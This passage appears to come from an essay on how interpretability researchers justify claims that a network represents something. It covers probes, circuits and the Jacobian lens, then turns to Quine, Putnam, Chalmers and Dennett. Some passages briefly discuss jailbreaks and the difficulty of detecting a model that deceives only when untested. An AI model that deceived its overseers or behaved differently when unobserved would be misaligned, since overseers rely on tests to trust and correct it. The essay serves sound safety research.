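Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement. In one Llama model, circuits for verb agreement had errors of 73% to 76%, so leaving that task out may explain part of the lower error in the last row.

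Changes to the method could have a larger effect. When the instruction-tuned Llama model did the years task, two variants of the method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. On the names task, two variants found circuits that shared only one connection, but both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so neither was a good explanation.

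Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report how much the circuits found on at least 100 resampled datasets overlap, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. Instability may come from small samples or approximate scores, or from minor connections that change while the core of the circuit stays the same, so it doesn't by itself show that several circuits are equally correct. A biased method can also return the same wrong circuit every time, so a stable circuit isn't necessarily correct.

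### Matching the claim to the evidence

A stable result can still fail in a new setting if the evidence supports only a weaker claim than the one being made. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers correlations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

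They illustrate the ladder with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusals, refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can influence refusal under the conditions they tested. This does not show that they have found the only mechanism, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A question on the top rung would be whether, if a certain activation had been different, the model would have refused a particular harmful request that it actually complied with.

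Anyone with the model's weights can investigate that last question by running the same prompt again with the activation changed. But the result depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, and Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't carry over to other prompts without a model of how the parts interact.

Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how they interpreted ordinary verbs. For instance, they accepted that "encodes" can imply a claim on the top rung, but many authors may mean less by it. They attribute the gaps between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

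Joshi and colleagues are mainly concerned with claims that have to hold outside the original data. Suppose that every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays and every gloomy one is about work. A direction fitted to this dataset could track mood or topic, and more data of the same kind would not show which. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what variation the data must contain for a method to recover the intended property. A developer who knew that mood and topic had to vary separately could check whether they do in the dataset before relying on the direction.

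### Reading and steering a robot's progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested three claims about the same property separately. They studied π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The property was task progress, measured as the share of time remaining, which falls from 1 to 0 over a successful run. They define the three claims as follows:

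- A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new inputs of the kind used in training.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after researchers change the parts of the input that determine it.
- It is steerable if shifting the activation to give the probe a new reading makes the model act as it would if the property really had that value.

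For a probe that computes *w*ᵀ*z* + *b* from an activation *z*, researchers steer the model by adding (new value − old value) × *w*/‖*w*‖² to *z*. Since *w*ᵀ*w* = ‖*w*‖², this changes the probe's output by exactly new value − old value.

Task progress was weakly decodable. A probe on the first set of activations in the model's language component explained 95% of the variance in progress. But when the researchers kept the images the same and changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple on it, the probe's output hardly changed. They then trained a new probe on a later layer and included examples with swapped instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the swaps but explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary runs.

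Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is strongly decodable. This seems generous, because the second probe was trained partly on swapped instructions and may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the images. It is also unclear what the correct output was. In a separate test, they changed the fruit named in the instruction, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. The first probe's output may therefore have been a fair description of what the robot was doing.

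The researchers tried steering, but shifting the first activations by 0.2 of the task did not change probe readings at later layers or bring the robot's actions closer to those from later in the task. They tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

The first layer's progress signal was still useful for an alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's reading with the progress expected for the elapsed time, and flagged runs in which the robot had fallen behind. They tested the alarm on image disturbances that two rival detectors had not been trained on. It separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.960, against 0.894 for the better rival. On unfamiliar tasks, the same rival scored higher, with 0.917 against 0.851.

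### Representations that a model can put into words

Some methods build a definition of representation into the measurement. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could put into words. They measured how a small change in a layer's activation *h* affects the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They then averaged the effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

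*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*.

To read an activation, they compute *Jh* and apply the model's last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to exclude words that an activation produces only in one context. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

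The lens gives the same reading in any coordinates. If we recode the layer as *Dh* and adjust the later weights to compensate, the matrix of derivatives becomes *JD*⁻¹, and (*JD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *Jh*.

The lens also assigns each token a direction in activation space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions may span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that can be made by adding a few token directions with non-negative weights. They usually allow at most 25 directions, a limit they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The part of an activation inside the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Unlike the lens's reading, this percentage depends on the layer's coordinates, because stretching an axis changes the variance and the distances used to find the nearest point in the J-space.

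In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". The researchers acknowledge that some such effect was bound to occur, since they had chosen the directions for their influence on the model's words.

A better test used concept vectors that the researchers found without the lens, by recording the model's activations when someone asked it about each concept. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6% or 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside parts, rescaled to the same size.

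The definition leaves out concepts that take more than one token to name and information that the model uses without being disposed to name it. When a passage called for an adjective, the model predicted one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only if the question asked for the part of speech. According to Anthropic, the J-space is not involved in speaking fluently, recalling simple facts or using correct grammar.

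Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which a model read a passage in Spanish and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. After the replacement, the model represented the passage as French if representing the language means being able to report it, but as Spanish if it means using the language to choose the next word.

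A developer who finds no sign of deception with the lens therefore cannot conclude that the model does not represent deception. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the same commentary that he replicated the study's core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to help researchers form hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives and miss important things. He distinguishes the J-space from the working memory it is supposed to approximate. We can compute the J-space from its definition, but we need empirical evidence to determine whether it captures the model's working memory.

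### Rewriting a claim about the user's age

Suppose that a developer wants a chat model to treat children differently and hears that "the model represents the user's age". The claim is too vague to test. A testable version might look like this, with invented figures:

> In this checkpoint, a linear logistic probe reads the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of the user's third message. We tested it on 2,000 English conversations in which users did not state their age. Half of the conversations were with users under 18, and none of the users appeared in the training data. The probe separates under-18s from adults with 84% accuracy, plus or minus 1.6 points. The same procedure reaches at most 74% on 100 copies of the model with random layers, and a classifier given only which words the user wrote reaches 76%.

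The margin of 1.6 points, calculated as 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/2,000), gives a 95% interval. It covers only the chance variation in which conversations were in the test. To measure stability, the developer should also retrain the probe on resampled data and report how often the probes agree. Since none of the 100 random copies matched the trained model, *p* is 1/101. The classifier that uses only the words shows how much a simpler tool could learn without looking inside the model.

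The result covers age only as two groups, so it does not show that the model distinguishes a 12-year-old user from a 16-year-old, or that it stores age as a number.

So far, this is a claim of weak decodability. The probe might have learned to detect any mention of school. To check, the developer could change "my homework" to "my pupils' homework" and see whether the reading moves towards adult. The developer could also ask for a story about a child and see whether the reading stays the same. A probe that passes both tests could still be tracking how young the user sounds. If an adult who writes like a teenager gets a reading of "under 18", the reading is wrong as a measure of age, though it may accurately reflect that impression.

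To claim that the probe's direction controls the model's replies, the developer needs separate measurements. For example, the developer might find that moving the activation along this direction raises the share of replies that suggest asking a parent from 4% to 30%, while moving it the same distance in random directions leaves the share below 6%. To claim that the model normally uses this direction, the developer could take ordinary conversations that differ in a single clue about age, swap only the activation's component along the direction, and check that the replies change to match the swapped clue. As with other swaps, the developer would have to rule out that the change came from a pathway that is active only during the intervention.

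How often the probe's flags are correct also depends on the mix of users. If only 5% of real users are under 18 and the probe is 84% accurate for both groups, it correctly flags 4.2% of all users and wrongly flags 15.2%. So only about 22% of the users it flags are under 18, even though its accuracy is the same as in the test.

### Are prediction and control enough?

A developer who only needs an alarm may not care what the model really represents. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar view from Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. They would then judge a method by its results on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as an SAE's reconstruction error. The robot alarm illustrates this view well because it worked even though the attempt to steer progress failed.

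*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this pragmatism, but adds that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. In the invented example, the age probe's 84% is less impressive compared with the 76% from the classifier that uses only words.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a chosen task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Before expecting it to, researchers have to rule out explanations of the success that would not hold elsewhere. They cite a 2025 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that probes built on SAE features failed when the data changed.

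Pragmatists can answer that researchers should also test on changed data. This is a good answer for the age probe, since a developer can collect conversations in other languages and on other subjects. It is less convincing for deception, because no one may be able to collect the most important cases in advance, such as a model that deceives only when it is not being tested. Causal analysis doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data vary. But a developer can use it to identify which assumption to worry about, in this case that the probe's direction means the same thing whether or not the model is being tested.

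## Does dependence on a criterion mean there is no fact of the matter?

Two developers with different criteria can give opposite answers about whether a network represents a user's age, even if neither made a measurement error. We might conclude that no fact about the network determines who is right, and that saying it "represents" age only means that it meets the criterion a researcher has chosen.

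Philosophers have argued over similar conclusions about meaning, computation and the mind. Some think there is no fact of the matter, while others think the world itself makes some descriptions better than others. A third group holds that the facts are real but relative to a criterion, and a fourth that a description is justified by what it predicts. A good account should explain why some criteria are bad, such as one that accepts a look-up table of a network's answers as an explanation of how the network works. It should also allow that a researcher can be wrong about a network, not just in disagreement with colleagues.

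### Quine's rabbit

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the example that Quine's claim about translation rests on. A translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is an owl.

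But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear. A second translator who takes "gavagai" to refer to undetached rabbit parts will fit all the speaker's answers equally well. Pointing to the ear and then the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, doesn't rule out the second translation. The second translator can take the speaker's words for "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and a yes then fits both translations. The second translator can keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others, just as we can recode a layer if we adjust the later weights to match.

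So far, the example shows only that the evidence doesn't single out one translation. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one scientific theory either, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we accept a theory of the whole physical world, that theory settles what trees are like but not which of the two translations is correct. He held that a question has no answer if all the physical facts leave it open, so he concluded that translation is indeterminate as well as underdetermined by the evidence.

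This reply assumes that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about what speakers say and do. Robert Kirk objected that, given this assumption, the indeterminacy follows without the general point about theories and evidence. Interpretability researchers have no reason to make this assumption, because they can look inside the network. Suppose two networks solve the matching task, but one stores (*a*, *b*) and the other stores (*a*, *ab*). They give the same answers, but if both pairs match and we force the first number to −1, only the network that stores (*a*, *b*) changes its answer.

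Quine's argument is harder to answer when the dispute is over content. Suppose a model that reads only text has a latent that activates on inputs about the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent could represent the bridge or text about the bridge. No input can distinguish the two, because every input about the bridge is also a text about it, much as every rabbit comes with rabbit parts. Changing the latent affects the model's answers in the same way whichever label we prefer. Teleosemantics would appeal to the model's training history, but even that may not be enough to decide between the two labels.

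Quine still thought people could translate well in practice. A translator chooses "rabbit" because it makes communication easier, and a researcher could likewise reject a criterion because it is inconvenient. Quine can also accept that a researcher may be wrong about anything the physical facts settle, such as what happens when we change a neuron. The hardest problem for Quine is that his argument also applies to our own words. Simon Blackburn and others object that people know what they mean by "rabbit", which would be impossible if there were nothing definite to know. If the argument shows that a latent has no definite content, it shows the same about the label a researcher gives it.

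### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even a rock carries out every computation of a certain kind. The kind is a finite-state automaton, a simple model of a computer with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument before criticising it. For an automaton without inputs, it goes as follows:

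1. Choose an automaton that alternates between states A and B. In the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, it should go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that gravity and radiation from natural clocks are always affecting it.
3. Group the rock's states by the minute. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ those in the second, and so on up to *s*₇.
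4. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
5. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock now goes through the automaton's states in the right order.

We could do the same for any other automaton without inputs by grouping the minutes differently.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall but would leave a deeper problem. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, but nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, so in his view a state is computational only relative to someone who gives it that role.

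Chalmers replies that a system carries out a computation only if it would also follow the rules in circumstances that don't arise. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that is in neither *a* nor *b*. An automaton may also have states that it doesn't enter on a particular run, such as a state C that always leads to D, and Putnam's mapping assigns no states of the rock to them. The rock matches only a trace of the automaton, the list of states from a single run. A videotape of someone's life matches the person in the same sense, but it can't respond to anything new.

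Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Philosophers can dispute whether a mind needs more than a trace, but interpretability researchers certainly need more, because recordings of a network on a thousand inputs are useful mainly for predicting what it will do on other inputs.

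### Clocks, dials and separate parts

Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough by itself. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Let [*i*, *j*] be the state with the clock at *i* and the dial at *j*. We map [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the states the automaton goes through from its starting state. If the automaton never reaches state C this way, we map [1, 2] to C, [2, 2] to the state that follows C, and so on. We use more dial settings until we have covered every state. All the transitions are reliable, including those that don't happen on the actual run, so the system implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

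Inputs make this harder, because the next state depends on the input as well as the current state. But Chalmers shows that a system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose a machine with a dial and such a record outputs 0 for every number it is given. It also implements an automaton that checks whether each number is prime before outputting 0. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind.

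Chalmers's solution is to describe computations by their parts. Each state of what he calls a combinatorial state automaton is a list of components, and the next value of each component depends on the present values of the others. A system implements the automaton only if a separate part of the system stands for each component and the parts affect one another as the rules require. Chalmers uses separate physical regions as the parts, though he notes that there are alternatives. Few physical systems have the right parts for a complicated automaton, and a rock very probably doesn't.

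It is hard to decide what counts as a part of a trained network. If each part must be a group of neurons, a change of coordinates can stop a layer from implementing an algorithm. But if we allow any reversible recoding, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that almost any network that does a task implements every algorithm for it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes this theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. The theorem's proof uses something like Chalmers's record of inputs, since each layer's activation identifies the input that produced it.

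Chalmers can explain why Putnam's mapping is bad, but we still need a reason to allow some recodings and exclude others. Even a strict rule might allow more than one answer. Shagrir, another philosopher of computation, examines whether Chalmers's theory or its rivals can rule out one system implementing several automata at once.

### Natural properties

Someone might object that Putnam's state *a* isn't a real state of the rock, because it lumps together whatever the rock was doing in four separate minutes. David Lewis's theory that some properties are more natural than others, independently of our interests, supports this objection. Having a certain mass is very natural, while Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue" is much less so. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one does.

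Lewis used naturalness to answer another of Putnam's arguments, that we could reassign what our words refer to and still keep all our accepted sentences true. He replied that a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit how people use it. If rabbits are a more natural kind of thing than undetached rabbit parts, "gavagai" can mean "rabbit" even though the speaker's answers fit both.

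Chalmers doesn't use this reply against Putnam, because he doubts that there is an objective difference between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Neural networks give some support to this doubt. Lewis suggested that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the most basic properties, such as those of physics. Defining a direction in activation space this way would require describing the chips that run the network. A single neuron would probably have a shorter definition than a direction that combines thousands of neurons, yet the later layers may use the direction.

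We could instead call a direction natural if the network's own circuits read it. This criterion is more promising, but it makes the network's causal structure the standard, and that structure doesn't always single out one direction. In the animal example, some circuits read the elephant direction and others read the size direction, so both would be natural.

Supporters of Lewis can explain why some criteria are bad: they pick out unnatural properties like grue. They can also accept that a researcher could be wrong even if all their predictions come true. But no experiment could then reveal the error, so we would need some other way to find out which description picks out the more natural properties.

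### Explanations inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi look for the favoured description in what the network has learned. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have captured some of the data's structure, and that its internal computations are an implicit explanation of its outputs. They call an ideal description of those computations the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that each of its steps matches the activations in the corresponding layer. An explanation may therefore be wrong even if it gives the same outputs as the network.

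Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts a defence of scientific realism. The theory of relativity makes satellite navigation accurate, and realists say that this success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle unless its internal states corresponded to things in the world. They also argue that when a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions for representation, it would be another miracle for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation.

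This reasoning works only if a false explanation would probably have failed the test. A circuit that predicted the effects of thousands of new swaps with a simple, fixed map would be impressive. But with no limit on the alignment map, even a false explanation can pass, so success would not be surprising. Supporters of the explanatory view therefore still need to know which criteria are too easy to pass.

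Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. An explanation's success may show that it is close to the truth, but another explanation could be equally close. In one small XOR network, twelve explanations passed all the swaps the researchers tried. Comparing explanations with the activations doesn't settle the choice between them either, because a complete record of the network's calculations matches every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say such a record usually isn't a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

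Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone who needs a guarantee of safety needs more detail than someone who wants to make a crude change to the network's behaviour, and people differ in which concepts they already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we must also choose a measure of precision.

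There could still be a unique ur-explanation if it is the full account and researchers' explanations are versions of it simplified for different purposes. A researcher who claimed that a layer stores (*a*, *b*) when it stores (*a*, *ab*) could then be wrong, given a stated level of precision and a stated set of allowed maps. But the only full account that everyone accepts is the record of weights and activations. We still have to answer the original question of whether there is also a single best account in terms of features.

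### Frames of reference

Physics gives a precise example of a fact that is real but relative. According to special relativity, whether two events happen at the same time depends on the observer's frame of reference, which for our purposes means how fast the observer is moving. If the events are separated by a time *t* and a distance *x* in one frame, then in a frame moving at speed *v* along the line between them the separations are

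*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) and *x*′ = (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light.

Suppose two flashes are simultaneous for one observer and 3 light-seconds apart, so *t* = 0. For an observer moving at 0.6*c*, the square root is 0.8. The time between the flashes is −1.8/0.8 = −2.25 seconds, so the flash ahead comes first. The distance between them is 3/0.8 = 3.75 light-seconds. Neither observer is wrong, and each can calculate the other's measurements. Both get the same value for the squared distance minus the squared time, since 3² − 0² = 9 and 3.75² − 2.25² = 9.

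Claims about representation may also be true or false relative to a criterion. For this to be more than an analogy, there must be a counterpart to the formulas that connect the frames. There is one when two researchers use different linear coordinates for a layer. If one records the activation as *h* and the other as *Dh*, the matrix *D* converts activations, and its inverse converts the weights of probes. The best score of a linear probe is the same for both researchers, just as the number 9 is the same for both observers.

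There is no such formula for converting the results of linear probes into the results of probes that can multiply. A linear logistic probe gets 0 bits of information about *ab* from a layer that outputs (*a*, *b*), and also 0 bits from a layer that outputs only *a*. A probe that can multiply gets up to 1 bit from the first layer but 0 bits from the second. The linear result is the same for both layers, so we can't use it to calculate the multiplying probe's result.

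A relativist could answer that this comparison is unfair. If we know only that two events are simultaneous in one frame, we can't say whether they are simultaneous in another, because we also need the distance between them. Likewise, someone who has the whole network rather than just a probe's score can work out whether it meets any given criterion by running the test. This is a good reply to the charge that relative facts are arbitrary. Once we fix the criterion and the inputs, the network determines the answer, and a researcher who reports a different one is mistaken.

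We can also infer some results under one criterion from results under another. For example, a quadratic probe can decode anything a linear probe can. But such rules mostly work in one direction, so we can use them to rank criteria by strictness but not to convert every result.

The relativist has no reason to exclude any criterion. Special relativity restricts which frames of reference are allowed, so an observer can't choose one that moves faster than light. Researchers have no comparable rule for which probes or alignment maps are allowed. If every criterion is acceptable, then Putnam's mapping is acceptable too, and a researcher who gets an unwelcome result can avoid it by switching to another criterion.

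### Patterns and glosses

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* suggests a way to exclude bad criteria. He held that a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by copying them out. Suppose a list of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places. Copying the list takes 1,000 bits. Giving the rule and the ten exceptions takes little more than 100, because about 10 bits can identify each place. The pattern is real by this test, even though the rule by itself is wrong for 1% of the digits.

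Dennett's best-known example is the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A glider is a group of five "on" squares that re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, someone who knows about gliders can predict where it will be after 400 steps without working out every square. Dennett thought people's beliefs are real in a similar sense as gliders, because we predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them.

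Putnam's mapping doesn't pick out a real pattern by this standard. It has to specify for each minute whether the rock's states count as *a* or *b*, which takes as much space as writing out the sequence of As and Bs. It also doesn't help us predict what the rock will do after 12:07. The same is true of an alignment map that stores the algorithm's answer for each pair of inputs. Such criteria are bad because the researcher supplies the pattern.

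Geiger, Harding and Icard also judge explanations by prediction, and they suggest why simple algorithms often predict well. A network learning a difficult task from limited examples may need the same general principles that let people describe the task briefly. They cite evidence that networks begin to generalise as general methods replace memorised answers. If networks do learn such principles, a short description that still predicts well on new inputs is likely to reflect something the network has learned.

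Frances Egan distinguishes a computational theory, which specifies the mathematical function a system computes, from a gloss, which describes what the system represents, such as edges or faces. In her view, the gloss connects the function with the system's surroundings and helps explain how computing it leads to success. In the matching task, the network multiplies *a* by *b*. "The faces match" is a gloss on *b*, and if the same numbers came from pairs of sounds, we would use a different gloss for the same computation.

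Egan's view fits the dispute about the Golden Gate latent. "The bridge" is a useful gloss for explaining why Claude gives the right colour, while "text about the bridge" may be better for explaining how it predicts the next word. But the gloss can't be entirely a matter of convenience if a developer relies on it. If a latent labelled "deception by the model" is active when the model summarises a novel about a liar, the label is wrong. Egan's view also needs an answer to Putnam, because a physical system computes a definite function only if something settles which numbers its states stand for. The software settles this for individual neurons, but not for the variables of an algorithm that researchers propose.

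Judging by prediction gives good answers to both of our questions, as long as the predictions cover new inputs and interventions. Suppose researchers train a deception probe only on tests and claim that it tracks false statements, but it fails to do so elsewhere. Their claim was wrong from the start, because it implied something false about what the probe would do. But the best description may still depend on what we want to predict and how many errors we will tolerate. Dennett accepted this. He thought that two people could attribute different beliefs to someone, each with some errors, and that there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs were the real ones. If the two descriptions will never differ in their predictions, it is hard to see what a realist adds by saying that one must be closer to the truth.

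### Vagueness and indeterminacy

Many unclear claims about representation are just vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet some people are clearly bald. Suppose a neuron outputs *a* plus random noise that follows a bell curve. If we guess that *a* is +1 whenever the output is positive, our accuracy falls as the noise increases:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy |
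|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% |
| 10 | 54.0% |

Looking for the exact amount of noise at which the neuron stops representing *a* would be silly, but that is no reason to doubt that it represents *a* when there is almost no noise. Researchers can deal with this vagueness by reporting the accuracy instead of a yes or no.

More precise measurements don't help when two descriptions are tied. In the two-number layer, for example, we can't determine which two of *a*, *b* and *ab* are basic from information alone. The layer carries all three properties perfectly, so this isn't a borderline case. The indeterminacy affects which two properties we call basic, but not whether the layer carries information about the shapes.

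Wholesale indeterminacy would mean that no claim about what a network represents is definitely true or false. Disagreement between criteria doesn't show this, because criteria can disagree about some claims and agree about others. Quine and Putnam offered arguments that apply to every claim, but Quine's depends on ignoring what happens inside a system, and Putnam's depends on a mapping that predicts nothing. Without those assumptions, we have to argue for indeterminacy case by case. The argument is fairly strong for the bridge latent in a text-only model. It is weak for the two readings of neuron *P* in the XOR circuit, because they predict different results from the same swap.
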